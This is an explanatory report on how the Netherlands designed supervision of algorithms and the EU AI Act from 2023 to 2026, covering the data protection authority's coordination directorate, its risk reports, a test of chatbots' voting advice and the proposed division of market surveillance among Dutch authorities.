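# Designing AI Act supervision in the Netherlands, 2023 to 2025

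## The algorithm coordination directorate and the law it prepared for

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets rules for AI systems that grow stricter with the risk a system poses. It applies directly in every member state, but each state must choose the national authorities that will do most of the enforcement. In January 2023, a year and a half before the AI Act entered into force, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), opened a directorate to coordinate the supervision of algorithms, the Directie Coördinatie Algoritmes (DCA). The DCA later advised the government about the AI Act together with the Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur (RDI), the inspectorate for digital infrastructure. In April 2026 the government put a draft implementation act out for consultation.

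### What the AI Act left to national authorities

The work of a supervisor under the AI Act depends on the kind of AI in question. The main categories, with the dates on which their rules were originally due to apply, are these:

| Category | What falls under it | Original date |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | Banned uses, such as manipulation and untargeted scraping of facial images | February 2025 |
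| General-purpose AI models | Models usable for many tasks, such as OpenAI's GPT models | August 2025 |
| Annex III systems | High-risk AI in eight areas of use, among them education, employment, public benefits and law enforcement | August 2026 |
| Transparency obligations (Article 50) | Duties to tell people that they are dealing with AI or with AI-made content | August 2026 |
| Annex I systems | High-risk AI in products that EU product law already regulates, such as machines, toys and medical devices | August 2027 |

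The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. For other AI systems, a member state needs market surveillance authorities, a term from EU product law, to check the systems and the firms that make or use them. These authorities can order a firm to correct a system or take it off the market, and can impose fines. For a toy with an AI component, this is close to what product inspectorates already do, but it was less obvious who should supervise software that ranks job applicants.

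The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and member states had until August 2025 to designate their authorities, six months after the prohibitions began to apply. In a written exchange between an MP and the economic affairs minister, Rajkowski and Beljaarts (2024), in *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*, the minister acknowledged the gap. A banned practice would be unlawful from the first day and a civil court could hear a case about it, but no Dutch supervisor could use its powers until a national statute provided for them. (In November 2025 the Commission proposed to move some of the later dates.)

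### Why the Netherlands did not wait

The early start goes back to the childcare benefits scandal, the *toeslagenaffaire*, in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and reclaimed their childcare benefits. Algorithms played a part. The tax authority had chosen to add nationality as a factor to its algorithm, as the digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom recalled in a June 2023 paper for the AP. *Inrichting algoritmetoezicht* (Nas and Ouburg, 2022), a study by the consultancy Privacy Company for the interior ministry, traced the decision to set up an algorithm supervisor quickly directly to the public uproar over the affair, which also led to many motions in parliament.

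The coalition agreement of 15 December 2021 promised an algorithm supervisor that would ensure algorithms were checked for transparency, discrimination and arbitrariness. Its budget annex assigned the money to the AP. The coalition had therefore chosen the AP to host the supervisor before the interior ministry began exploring, in the spring of 2022, what the supervisor should do.

In 2019 the consultancy Hooghiemstra & Partners had advised against a separate algorithm supervisor for the time being. The firm found no gaps in the legal powers of the bodies that supervise government algorithms. It reasoned that an algorithm is a means by which an authority carries out its task, so whoever supervises the task also supervises the algorithm. The Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR) had preferred to leave the enforcement of AI rules to sector supervisors, according to the law firm Pinsent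 Masons' *Regulator of algorithms established in the Netherlands*.

The people the ministry consulted in 2022 tended to take the same view. It held one session with nine supervisors in October and four with experts in November. Many of the experts thought that no single supervisor could oversee all algorithms, because judging a risk requires knowledge of the sector in which it arises. They wanted the new supervisor to help existing ones work together. They were unenthusiastic about a public complaints desk, since citizens already faced what participants called a jungle of desks. They also thought a shared complaints database would be expensive and doubted its usefulness.

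Alexandra van Huffelen, the state secretary responsible for digitalisation, took this approach in her design note to parliament of 22 December 2022, the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2022). All existing supervisors would keep their powers, and the new one would strengthen them from 1 January 2023.

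### Three tasks

The DCA's subject is broader than the AI Act's. The interior ministry adopted the Netherlands Court of Audit's definition of an algorithm as a set of rules and instructions that a computer follows automatically to solve a problem or answer a question. Nas and Ouburg noted that this definition, strictly speaking, includes a pivot table in a spreadsheet.

One of the DCA's tasks is to spot risks that cut across sectors. It gathers signals from other supervisors, interest groups, researchers and the public and looks for patterns in them, paying particular attention to discrimination, exclusion and a lack of transparency. If it finds a risk, a sector supervisor may investigate under its own powers, or several may investigate jointly where the law allows. Ministries can use the findings for policy, and since July 2023 the DCA has published them in a twice-yearly risk report.

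Another of the DCA's tasks was coordination. Nas and Ouburg counted at least 22 existing supervisors with some stake in algorithms, and seven other relevant bodies. Those the ministry spoke to varied greatly in how much they did about algorithms, and many wanted to exchange concrete cases and experience with particular interventions. The DCA was to organise meetings, find out what supervisors needed from one another, and map who supervised what to find gaps.

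The DCA also helps explain norms. Dutch officials distinguish *normuitleg*, an account of what a legal rule means in practice, from guidance on how to comply with it. A hospital or municipality may come under several supervisors and benefits if they interpret related rules in the same way. The design note mentions small public authorities and technology startups as audiences. The DCA can propose topics and bring supervisors' interpretations together, but a joint interpretation requires the supervisors concerned to cooperate.

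### A directorate beside the enforcers

The AP is an independent body, and the DCA is one of its directorates. For the new tasks, the interior ministry is the client and the AP is the contractor, while the Minister for Legal Protection oversees the funding, which comes from the justice budget.

The AP's older job is to enforce data protection law, chiefly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Under the GDPR it can issue warnings, halt unlawful processing and impose fines, including when an algorithm does the processing. These powers cover only algorithms that handle personal data. The DCA may look at any algorithm but has no enforcement powers. If an algorithm handles no personal data, another supervisor has to act: the consumer and market authority (ACM) if it misleads consumers, for instance, or the RDI if it threatens the stability of a telecom network.

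The two jobs have separate funding. From 2023, the AP received €2.61 million a year for supervising algorithms under the GDPR, more than twice the DCA's first-year budget. Outsiders easily confused the two jobs. At the launch, the Dutch trade magazine Computable reported that the AP would investigate algorithms and could impose fines, and that it was the only party that could do so. The AP's power to fine comes from its data protection work, and other supervisors can also impose sanctions.

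Much of the coordination runs through the Samenwerkingsplatform Digitale Toezichthouders (SDT), a cooperation platform of digital supervisors. Its members are the AP, the ACM, the financial markets authority (AFM) and the media authority (CvdM). In March 2023 the SDT announced two chambers, one for supervising online platforms and one for explaining norms on algorithms and AI. Supervisors outside the SDT can take part in both. By the end of the year, a broad group of supervisors could align their positions in the Algorithm and AI Chamber, including at board level.

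When it began work, an AI working group under the council of inspectorates already included more than twenty supervisors. When Van Huffelen met the heads of seven supervisors on 27 March 2023, some of them warned against having too many consultative bodies. The SDT undertook to coordinate its board-level talks with the working groups of officials so that no additional forum would be needed.

### Who has the last word

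Members of parliament immediately noticed the missing powers. The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2023), the record of a lower-house committee debate on 15 February 2023, shows objections from the left and the centre. Van Baarle of DENK described the new body as a supervisor that does not supervise. He wanted one whose daily work would be to walk into organisations and tell them to open their drawers and computers. Slootweg of the Christian Democrats thought "expertise centre" was a better description, and the term remained in use. Leijten of the Socialist Party suggested that the Court of Audit, which does open up and test algorithms, might be the more logical choice.

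The sharpest questions concerned *doorzettingsmacht*, the power to push a decision through against the will of others. Slootweg asked how much of this power the DCA had when supervisors needed to agree on a joint explanation of norms. Bouchallikh of GroenLinks asked how the government would guarantee the DCA the final say, and what the escalation steps would be if supervisors could not agree. Kathmann of the Labour Party asked what would happen if other supervisors refused to cooperate.

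Van Huffelen answered that the AP could investigate and fine wherever an algorithm processed personal data, and had already fined the tax authority. She conceded that the broader supervision of algorithms still lacked a legal basis, and expected the AI Act to bring extra powers. Leijten objected that the AP could not take an algorithm out of service. This was true only of algorithms that do not process personal data, because the AP can halt unlawful processing of such data. In a motion the following month, *Motie van het lid Leijten* (Leijten, 2023), she stated that the AP was not an algorithm supervisor and would have to function as an expertise centre.

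The government's formal answer came on 24 May 2023, in another *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2023). Van Huffelen defined *doorzettingsmacht* as the authority to cast the deciding vote when positions differ, and wrote that no supervisor had it over algorithms. Each supervisor decides how to use its own powers. The AP decides on data protection law, while the central bank (DNB) and the AFM determine how to apply the norms for financial markets. Her example of an overlap was an algorithm that processes personal data in health care, where both the AP and the health inspectorate may have authority to act. It is then up to them to agree on enforcement, through the SDT or through existing cooperation agreements between supervisors.

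There is a good case for this answer, because a deciding vote for the AP would have put a data protection authority above the central bank on finance and above the health inspectorate on care, where the experts of 2022 thought sector knowledge mattered most. Seinen, a partner at Pinsent Masons, already saw a real risk that the AP would focus too much on personal data and lack expertise in other areas of law. But Kathmann's question remained open. If two supervisors interpret a rule differently and neither gives way, the DCA can do little more than convene another meeting. In March the seven supervisors had asked for a structure that left no gaps and kept them out of each other's areas, and the government offered them consultation as the way to achieve this.

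In a June 2023 paper, Bits of Freedom considered the problem from the citizen's perspective. The paper listed several Dutch cases besides the benefits scandal, including a Rotterdam algorithm for detecting welfare fraud that cast suspicion on vulnerable groups and a foreign ministry algorithm for visa applications. Bits of Freedom argued that organisations were taking such risks because they got away with it. It asked for a supervisor to whom people could bring complaints and concerns, for enforced transparency and explainability, and for active supervision with fines. The organisation wrote that the country needed an algorithm supervisor, but that the DCA could not really be called one because it was not open to citizens and had no additional powers.

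The government met these wishes only in part. It had already rejected a new complaints desk in 2022, on its experts' advice, and later asked the DCA to map the existing ones instead. For fines, it pointed to the AP's powers under the GDPR and to other supervisors. For transparency, it had launched a public register of government algorithms in December 2022, but registration was voluntary, and a year later Van Huffelen still wanted to consider any legal duty together with the AI Act.

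### Money and staff

The DCA received €1 million for 2023, €2 million for 2024 and €3 million for 2025, with €3.6 million a year from 2026. Nas and Ouburg estimated that €1 million would pay for about 6.5 full-time staff. They did not expect visibly better supervision in the first year, because the money would go mainly into knowledge and cooperation. The magazine Computable counted 15 people at the launch. It did not clearly separate the directorate from the AP's enforcement work, which may partly explain the difference, but the estimate also does not account for part-time staff or people on other AP budgets.

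Critics quoted by the magazine called the budget a drop in the ocean. The AP's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, said after the festivities that staffing at the authority as a whole was still far too low. Seinen compared the new directorate to "adding another wing whilst the main house is on fire". The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Jaarplan 2023* lists almost 245 employees and a total budget of €35 million, due to rise to €42 million in 2026. The AP wanted about €100 million a year. It received more than 13,000 complaints annually and could not deal with them in time. It also reported having nobody available to explain norms, although it had just taken on the task of getting other supervisors to explain norms together.

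In the February debate, Leijten asked how an underfunded AP was supposed to cope, and how parliament could avoid finding in three years' time that it had built a structure without supervision. Van Huffelen replied that the AP had received money for the new work and had hired a group of people. She added that whether this was enough would need watching, especially once the AI Act brought further tasks. In the May letter, she responded more narrowly on the AP's expertise, saying that the AP did not supervise everything to do with AI and knew enough about the protection of personal data. That is a fair reply to the question of whether the AP could test every algorithm, but it does not address the complaints backlog.

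### The expansion of December 2023

The design note had deferred to 2023 the questions of how to spend the growing budget and whether the DCA needed new legal tasks and powers. On 21 December 2023, Van Huffelen reported on both in a further *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2023).

On the first, the budget doubled to €2 million for 2024 and the three tasks stayed as they were. The ministry had consulted 36 experts in May, and they had advised against adding more, partly because the existing goals were already ambitious for the money. Within those goals the DCA took on extra activities:

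- It would set up a structure through which supervisors pass on signals of their own accord, and broaden the expertise in its team.
- It would make an overview of the existing desks for complaints about algorithms and examine whether citizens could find them.
- It would provide accessible information for people who use algorithms, including generative AI, and for people whom algorithms might harm.
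- It would help to connect Dutch supervision with international treaties and standards, and bring Dutch findings to international forums.

The design note suggested several possible roles for the algorithm coordination directorate (DCA), such as checking whether public bodies fill in the algorithm register or carry out human rights assessments before they deploy a system. A year later, the DCA had gained no enforcement powers. Neither duty existed in law, and the government wanted to align both with the AI Act, on which EU negotiators had just reached a political agreement.

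The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2024) records a committee debate on 17 April 2024 in which the subject came up again. Valize of the PVV asked whether the DCA had enough people to meet its goals, given all the European legislation on its way. Six Dijkstra of NSC said he would rather have a strong, well-equipped AP with real *doorzettingsmacht* than expensive outside consultants combing through citizens' data.

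By then the DCA's most consequential work was preparing for the AI Act. The Ministry of Economic Affairs gave the DCA and the RDI a combined €3.1 million for this work for 2024, more than the DCA's regular budget for the year. In return, the two were to advise on which authority should supervise what. Beljaarts told parliament in September that the government would then choose an arrangement and write it into an implementation act.

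## The reports on algorithm and AI risks

Between July 2023 and February 2026 the DCA published six reports on how algorithms and AI affect people in the Netherlands. The directorate has no enforcement powers, so it depends heavily on persuasion. It writes for public bodies, companies, politicians and the public, and tells them about risks early enough for them to act. In each edition it makes requests of specific readers, such as asking the cabinet for a legal duty, or asking organisations that do not know how well they control their own systems to be more cautious.

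### From signals to a risk picture

The first edition, the Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands* (2023), set the scope of the reports. The DCA looks at systems that can affect individuals, groups or society as a whole, from a single fixed algorithm to a neural network, and does not distinguish between algorithms and AI. It usually leaves out algorithms that serve mainly as a safeguard inside a product or process, because it expects them to have no effect on fundamental rights.

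For the second edition, the Dutch Data Protection Authority's *AI & Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands* (2024), the DCA drew on its network of supervisors, analyses by public agencies, its own observations and conversations with more than 100 Dutch and international organisations. It also followed individual cases. A student at VU Amsterdam believed that exam software failed to recognise her face because of her dark skin, but the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found no discrimination, since she had had no more trouble than other students. The dating app Breeze asked the Institute to judge its plan for correcting its algorithm. The Institute held that Breeze had to show users with dark skin or of non-Dutch origin to others as often as it showed everyone else.

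Complaints were also scarce. Only a few Dutch supervisors received any from citizens about algorithms, which the AP attributed to a lack of transparency and reporting duties. People who do not know that an algorithm is involved have no reason to complain about it. The DCA also used an OECD monitor that counts AI incidents in news articles worldwide, where the number had risen about tenfold in a year. The AP thought these were probably only a small part of the total, but it also acknowledged that generative AI had attracted much attention in 2023. The count therefore does not show how much of the rise came from more harm and how much from more news coverage.

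The DCA sums up its material in an overall picture of how well the Netherlands controls algorithms and AI. In recent editions this covers nine areas, each rated on a four-step scale from "on course" to "insufficient progress". The ratings for five of them come from the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI- & Algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2025) and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026):

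| Area | February 2025 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025/2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and powers for supervising AI | On course | Needs attention | Insufficient progress |
| Harmonised, usable standards | Insufficient progress | Needs extra attention | Insufficient progress |
| Registration and transparency | Needs extra attention | Insufficient progress | Insufficient progress |
| Insight into incidents | Insufficient progress | Insufficient progress | Insufficient progress |
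| Governance, risk control and auditing | Needs extra attention | Needs extra attention | Needs extra attention |

The ratings are judgements, each explained in a sentence or two. The AP notes that the required level of control rises every year as AI spreads, so a rating can fall even if nobody has become more careless. Some ratings are also hard to interpret. The area covering public trust in AI, as well as attention to and knowledge about AI, was rated "on course" in February 2026, although the AP called that trust fragile. The fall in the first row is easier to understand, because within a year the Netherlands had missed its deadline for organising supervision and the European Commission had proposed postponing part of the AI Act.

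### The first two editions

In July 2023 public debate was largely about ChatGPT, but the DCA spent much of its first report on older and simpler systems. One was the police's Crime Anticipation System (CAS), which divides the country into 125-metre squares and predicts the chance that someone will report a crime in each. The police leave out crimes detected by their own patrols so the system does not keep sending officers back to the same places. The AP pointed out that this does not remove all bias. People in some neighbourhoods report crime more readily than in others, and public statistics on income or household composition can act as proxies for ethnicity.

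Municipalities were using algorithms to estimate who might commit welfare fraud. Such a system might rate a hairdresser as a higher risk than a lawyer, or a tenant as a higher risk than a homeowner, and the people it flags struggle to find out why. In May 2023 the AP asked five municipalities to explain their use of one such tool, the "fraud scorecard". A month later the education minister stopped a fraud detection algorithm at DUO, the agency that runs student finance, after journalists investigated possible discrimination. The DCA saw this as a sign of weak internal control, because DUO should have found the problem itself.

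The DCA called on the outgoing cabinet and both houses of parliament to speed up legal transparency requirements, clear rules and stronger oversight. It advised organisations that doubted their own risk management to be cautious with algorithms. Public bodies were to identify their algorithms and the risks by the first half of 2024, so that they would know which ones the AI Act might classify as high-risk. They were then to enter these in the public register. The DCA did not want anyone to wait for the AI Act, because its rules would not apply for several years. Even then, the makers of many high-risk systems could assess their own compliance, so a faulty system could do damage before a supervisor took it off the market.

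In the winter 2023/2024 edition, the DCA cautiously estimated that risks had grown over the year. Organisations were adopting generative AI quickly, while legal frameworks and product standards were still in development. The AP saw risks to individual users and to society, and open questions about whether these systems were legal. It wanted the European supervision of foundation models, the large models behind these applications, to be worked out in more detail. The edition also covered algorithms that manage workers, from bus drivers to care staff, and adaptive learning systems in schools.

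Its main proposal was a national master plan for algorithms and AI. The AP compared it to the Delta Plan, the Dutch flood defence programme, and gave it five elements:

- human control of algorithms and AI
- secure applications and systems
- organisations that are in control of what they use
- a national ecosystem and infrastructure for AI
- international standards and cooperation

The comparison showed the scale of the effort the AP had in mind. It would take a long time and include economic policy and safety as well as setting up supervision.

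### The editions from 2024 to 2026

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) published the third edition, *Rapportage AI- & Algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2024), in July 2024 and asked everyone from ministers to consumers to stay vigilant. According to Computable's *AP waarschuwt voor incidenten met ai* (2024), the AP again found that risk control was not keeping pace with the use of the technology, and that organisations doubted how well they knew the risks they were taking.

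The most original part of this edition was a study of democratic control in municipalities. Officials who carry out social policy have some discretion in how they treat a case. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) explained in a later position paper that algorithms and their developers increasingly determine how that discretion is used. Several safeguards that would let elected politicians control this were missing, starting with knowledge of which algorithms the municipality uses.

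The fourth edition, published in February 2025, covered chatbots that people use as friends or therapists. The fifth, published that summer, included the timetable for the Dutch regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which authorities advise developers on how a new system can meet the AI Act. PPC Land's *Netherlands regulatory sandbox to launch by 2026 as EU clarifies AI rules* reported that the sandbox was due to start by August 2026.

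The sixth edition came out in February 2026. By then the title no longer included the word "risks". Its theme was recruitment, where both employers and applicants now use AI. Some employers filter candidates with online games, and the AP could not tell from the outside how the scores predict whether someone suits the job. In one online assessment, the employer receives more detailed results than the candidate, who has little chance of contesting results they cannot see. Public information about which recruitment systems exist and who uses them was also limited, so the DCA could describe practices it found worrying but not how common they were.

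### Testing chatbots

Chatbots are one of the few kinds of AI that a body without special powers can test for itself, because anyone can use them. On 21 October 2025, eight days before a parliamentary election, the AP published a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat, the chatbot of the French company Mistral. It had used the statements in two established Dutch voting aids, StemWijzer and Kieskompas, to build voter profiles that each matched a particular party. It asked the chatbots for the three best parties for each profile and compared their answers with the party the profile was built to match.

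Accounts of the sample size differ. *Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025) gives 200 profiles for each party in parliament, while Al Jazeera's *Don't ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) gives 1,500 in all, which would be 100 for each of the fifteen parties.

The chatbots put the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56 percent of cases, and one chatbot did so in more than 80 percent, according to Security Management's *AP waarschuwt chatbots geven vertekend stemadvies*. Dutch News' *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) puts the PVV's share at 30 percent and GroenLinks-PvdA's at 25 percent. If the chatbots had matched every profile to its own party, these two would have come first about 13 percent of the time. The chatbots almost never put BBB, CDA, SGP or DENK first. The AP called this a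 vacuum cleaner effect, in which one party on each side draws in the profiles around it and the centre nearly disappears.

This is the strongest evidence in the series, because the AP knew the right answer for each profile and could count the errors. The test covered only the chatbots available in autumn 2025, and it used tidy profiles rather than real voters with mixed views. It did not measure how many people asked a chatbot for advice or followed it.

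The findings on companion chatbots are less precise. The AP concluded that these apps were generally not transparent or reliable enough and were risky in a crisis, such as acute distress, and it warned that users could become dependent on them. In 2026 the AP wrote that this kind of use seemed to have increased, and that the real number of incidents was probably higher than the known number. Such underreporting is plausible because many of these conversations never come to light, but it remains an assumption.

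### What the government did with the advice

The government does not have to respond to the reports. It replied to the fourth edition on 21 August 2025, half a year after publication, because the lower house's digital affairs committee had asked it to. State secretary Van Marum of the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties agreed with most of the AP's analysis and adopted the less demanding suggestions. He said he would take European standards into account in the government's handbook for responsible algorithm use, and had already added examples of maturity models, which organisations can use to judge how well they manage AI. Earlier advice from the AP had also helped shape the government's position on its own use of generative AI.

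Van Marum was less forthcoming on the harder requests. The AP wanted more research into chatbots as therapists. He replied that nobody was researching this specifically, and pointed to a subsidised project by a group of hospitals to validate language models for health care. For companion chatbots in general, he referred to the AI Act's transparency obligations, but a notice that a chatbot is a machine does little for someone who already knows this and has become dependent on it anyway.

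The government had announced in 2022 that it would make registration of high-risk government algorithms compulsory, and the AP had been asking for this since 2023. In August 2025 Van Marum was still exploring whether compulsory registration was desirable. Central government organisations had already agreed to register all their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025.

The master plan did not come about in the form the AP had proposed. The Dutch Digitalisation Strategy of July 2025 made AI one of its priorities, but it mainly concerns the government's own digital services and greater strategic autonomy. The AP feared that these aims would overshadow responsible use. In February 2026 it asked the incoming cabinet to invest in the register and the handbook, fund supervisors properly, and maintain attention to responsible use.

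The voting test had a quicker but small effect. In early 2026, AI-built voting aids for the municipal elections recommended parties that were not standing. In *Vragen van het lid Bikker (ChristenUnie) aan de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken* (Bikker and Heerma, 2026), an MP asked what the government had done with the AP's findings. Interior minister Heerma answered that he had spoken to chatbot companies, partly because of the report, and was examining whether the state should help safeguard the reliability of voting aids. The state had always stayed away from voting aids to remain neutral in elections. He confirmed that no Dutch authority had the power to act against an unreliable AI voting aid. One of the sites, keus.nl, had gone offline only because its maker took it down.

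### Signals and counts

In October 2024, a few months after the DCA's target date for identifying government algorithms, the Netherlands Court of Audit reported 433 AI systems at 70 central government organisations. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems they used, and only 5 percent of the systems were in the public register.

The Court's figures support the DCA's warnings and also show that they had lacked a total count of the government's systems. In its second edition, the DCA had welcomed a significant increase in registrations, but without that total nobody could tell whether the register held most of the systems or hardly any.

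The DCA has since made such comparisons itself. Its sixth edition compared the register with an inventory that ministries had made for the AI Act. The inventory listed 370 algorithms, while ministries and their agencies had 199 in the register in July 2025 and 232 in November. Even if all 232 were also in the inventory, more than a third of the algorithms it listed would be missing from the register. The AP also found that nearly 20 percent of the entries public bodies added or changed in the second half of 2025 concerned secure email or the anonymising of documents, while 15 percent concerned core municipal tasks in social services and care. There was some progress on important systems, as the police had registered CAS, whose sparse public documentation the DCA had criticised in 2023.

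These figures concern paperwork, and a registered system can still discriminate. Detecting this requires examining the system from the inside, and the AP's data protection powers allow a closer examination than the DCA's signals do. The sixth edition drew on an AP investigation of the tax authority, which uses more than a hundred models to select tax returns and other cases for checks. A large share of the selection criteria were based on general experience or had no recorded reasons, and the tax authority had carried out a privacy assessment for only a small share of the models. According to Dagblad010's *Belastingdienst voldoet niet aan privacyregels, oordeelt waakhond* (2026), the tax authority still failed ten of the twelve parts of an AP check by November 2026. It could not show that humans played a meaningful part in algorithmic decisions, and it did too little to prevent discrimination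 in its automated selection.

Less is known about the use of AI outside government. In October 2026 the AP published the results of a sample of debt collection agencies, described in Nieuws.nl's *AP ziet mogelijke risico's bij inzet van AI door incassobureaus* (2026). Agencies use AI to estimate the chance of recovering a debt and to search registers and the internet for information about debtors, including their social media activity. The AP warned of wrong decisions, discrimination and unequal treatment. To learn how many debtors this has happened to, it would have to compare the agencies' decisions with what the debtors owed and could pay.

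## The joint advice on who should supervise what

The AI Act gives market surveillance authorities the powers that the DCA lacks. The AP and the RDI sent the government three letters advising which Dutch bodies should take on that role: an outline on 7 November 2023, a proposal for Annex III and the prohibited practices on 16 May 2024, and a final advice on 7 November 2024. The final letter, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens and RDI's *3e advies toezichtsstructuur AI-verordening* (2024), covers the remaining parts of the AI Act and reprints the first two letters.

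The RDI took part as chair of a national working group on AI supervision, and the AP as coordinator of algorithm supervision. Other supervisors contributed through workshops and by exchanging memos. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP and RDI* (2024), a June press release, mentions 20 other supervisors, but Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Bouwen aan de waardengedreven inzet van AI-systemen* (2024), an October position paper, mentions just over ten. The council of inspectorates and the SDT's Algorithm and AI Chamber approved each letter before it went out.

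### Two options for Annex III

Deciding who should supervise AI was simpler for products already covered by EU product law. Five Dutch inspectorates check these products, and the supervisors proposed from the start that the same five should check any AI in them.

Annex III was harder. EU negotiators were still working on the AI Act when the first letter, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens and RDI's *1e (tussen)advies toezichtstructuur AI Verordening* (2023), went out, but the draft already listed eight high-risk areas with some 25 to 30 specific uses. Apart from critical infrastructure, most of these were outside the remit of the five inspectorates. The supervisors saw two options:

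- Each area could go to the nearest sector supervisor, which might have to change its role and the way it worked.
- An area could go to one broad market surveillance authority, which would draw on the sector supervisor's knowledge.

The government could choose separately for each area, but the first option could not cover all of Annex III. Some areas, such as access to public services, had no single matching sector supervisor, so the government would need a broad authority in any case.

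The AI Act allows a country to have several market surveillance authorities. According to the law professors Meuwese and Wolswinkel (2024), in *De Europese AI-verordening*, the Netherlands had pressed for this option in the negotiations. They still thought the AP had the best credentials for the role, since it already presented itself as the coordinating supervisor of algorithms and AI.

### Why the supervisors preferred a broad authority

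For each area in Annex III, the supervisors then listed the bodies involved, with their goals, mandates and powers, and compared these with what the AI Act requires of a market surveillance authority. For most areas, they concluded that the sector supervisor was not the obvious choice.

One reason was that market surveillance also covers the companies that make, import and distribute AI systems, and these may be well outside an inspectorate's sector. The market surveillance authority has to judge whether a maker has dealt with the risks, while the education inspectorate sees what AI does in schools and the labour inspectorate sees what it does at work.

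Another consideration was expertise in fundamental rights. Sector supervisors protect some of these rights in their own fields, but the AI Act covers a wide range, including equal treatment, privacy and legal protection. Each inspectorate would also have needed a much larger mandate and its own AI specialists. The supervisors thought this would fit poorly with the inspectorates' existing goals and would cost more than building the knowledge in one place.

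The AI Act already assigns AI in financial services in principle to the existing financial supervisors, which in the Netherlands are the AFM and DNB. For law enforcement, migration, justice and democratic processes, it requires a data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions of independence. This left the Dutch supervisors a choice mainly in education, employment, public benefits, emergency services and some uses of biometrics.

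They proposed the AP for all of these. The AP was gaining experience through the DCA in spotting risks to fundamental rights, and as data protection authority it already supervised IT companies and the organisations that use their systems. Wolfsen, the AP's chair, added in June 2024 that companies developing such AI often serve more than one sector, so a single authority would have a better overview.

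The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the EU's national data protection authorities work together, took a similar view. On 16 July 2024, in its *Verklaring 3/2024 over de rol van gegevensbeschermingsautoriteiten* (2024), the board recommended data protection authorities as supervisors for the areas with special independence requirements. It asked member states to consider them for the rest of Annex III too, except where the AI Act prescribes another body, as in finance. It pointed to their independence and experience in assessing risks to fundamental rights. It also expected the impact assessments required by data protection law and the AI Act to be closely linked, which is a good reason to have one body look at both.

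The EDPB is not neutral on this, since its members would gain the new powers. Its statement came two months after the Dutch proposal and so cannot have shaped it, but Wolfsen cited the statement in November to support the AP's role.

### The proposed allocation

The table combines the proposals of May and November 2024.

| Part of the AI Act | Proposed authority | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Annex I: AI in regulated products | The five existing product authorities | RDI for cases that fit no single domain |
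| Annex III: critical infrastructure | RDI or ILT, depending on the domain | None |
| Annex III: credit scoring, and pricing of life and health insurance | AFM and DNB | AP outside financial services |
| Annex III: all other areas | AP | None |
| Prohibited practices | AP | AFM for manipulation and exploitation by financial institutions |
| Transparency obligations | AP | AFM and DNB for most duties of financial institutions |

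The five product authorities keep the products they already supervise. The food and consumer product authority (NVWA) supervises toys and gas appliances, the labour inspectorate (NLA) lifts and pressure equipment, and the health and youth care inspectorate (IGJ) medical devices. The environment and transport inspectorate (ILT) supervises pleasure craft and cableways, and the RDI radio equipment. For machines and protective equipment, the NVWA covers consumer products and the NLA professional ones.

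Even here the boundaries are not always clear. The NLA supervises professional machines and the NVWA supervises food. The supervisors did not know which of the two would be responsible if an AI failure caused a professional machine to produce unsafe food.

In critical infrastructure, the ILT would usually supervise road traffic and water, and the RDI would supervise digital infrastructure, gas, heating and electricity. The AP is less suited to emergency services than to most areas, because a system that ranks emergency calls can endanger people's health as well as their rights. The supervisors so wanted the AP to work closely with the IGJ and the justice and security inspectorate in this area.

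For the prohibited practices, the AP was the natural choice where a ban is closely tied to an area of Annex III or to data protection, as with biometric categorisation or the scraping of facial images. The bans on manipulation, exploiting vulnerabilities and social scoring are less closely tied to these areas, but the supervisors recommended the AP for them too, partly because it would already be enforcing most of the other bans.

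The supervisors preferred a single authority for the transparency obligations. They considered dividing these duties along the lines of Annexes I and III, but the duties also apply to many systems that are not high-risk, such as a municipality's chatbot or software that generates images. A divided arrangement would have needed one more authority for the remaining systems. The duties also serve a different purpose, which is to let people know what they are looking at or talking to.

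### The RDI's role and general-purpose models

The RDI would coordinate supervision under Annex I. It would help the other product authorities with difficult technical questions, collect information for reports to the European Commission, and raise problems that nobody else was dealing with. Each authority would still need enough knowledge to judge what AI does in the products it supervises.

The RDI would also supervise AI systems that do not fit the domain of one product authority. It would need new powers for this, and it might enforce the rules itself or together with others. The supervisors left the details for later.

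They proposed a similar arrangement for the outside assessors who certify some high-risk products. The notifying authorities that approve these assessors under existing product law would continue to do so. The RDI would handle applications from assessors seeking approval for the AI Act alone or for work across several domains.

The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, but national authorities supervise many of the systems that companies build with them. For example, if a Dutch company uses a general-purpose model in a recruitment tool, the AP would supervise the tool and the AI Office would supervise the model. The national authority can ask the AI Office for information about the model or request an investigation.

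Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens and RDI said the AI Office could not do all of this work, because the AI Act limits the office's supervision of some open-source models and there are too many general-purpose models for it to examine each one. National supervisors are also likely to notice the effects first, because they are closer to the organisations that use the models.

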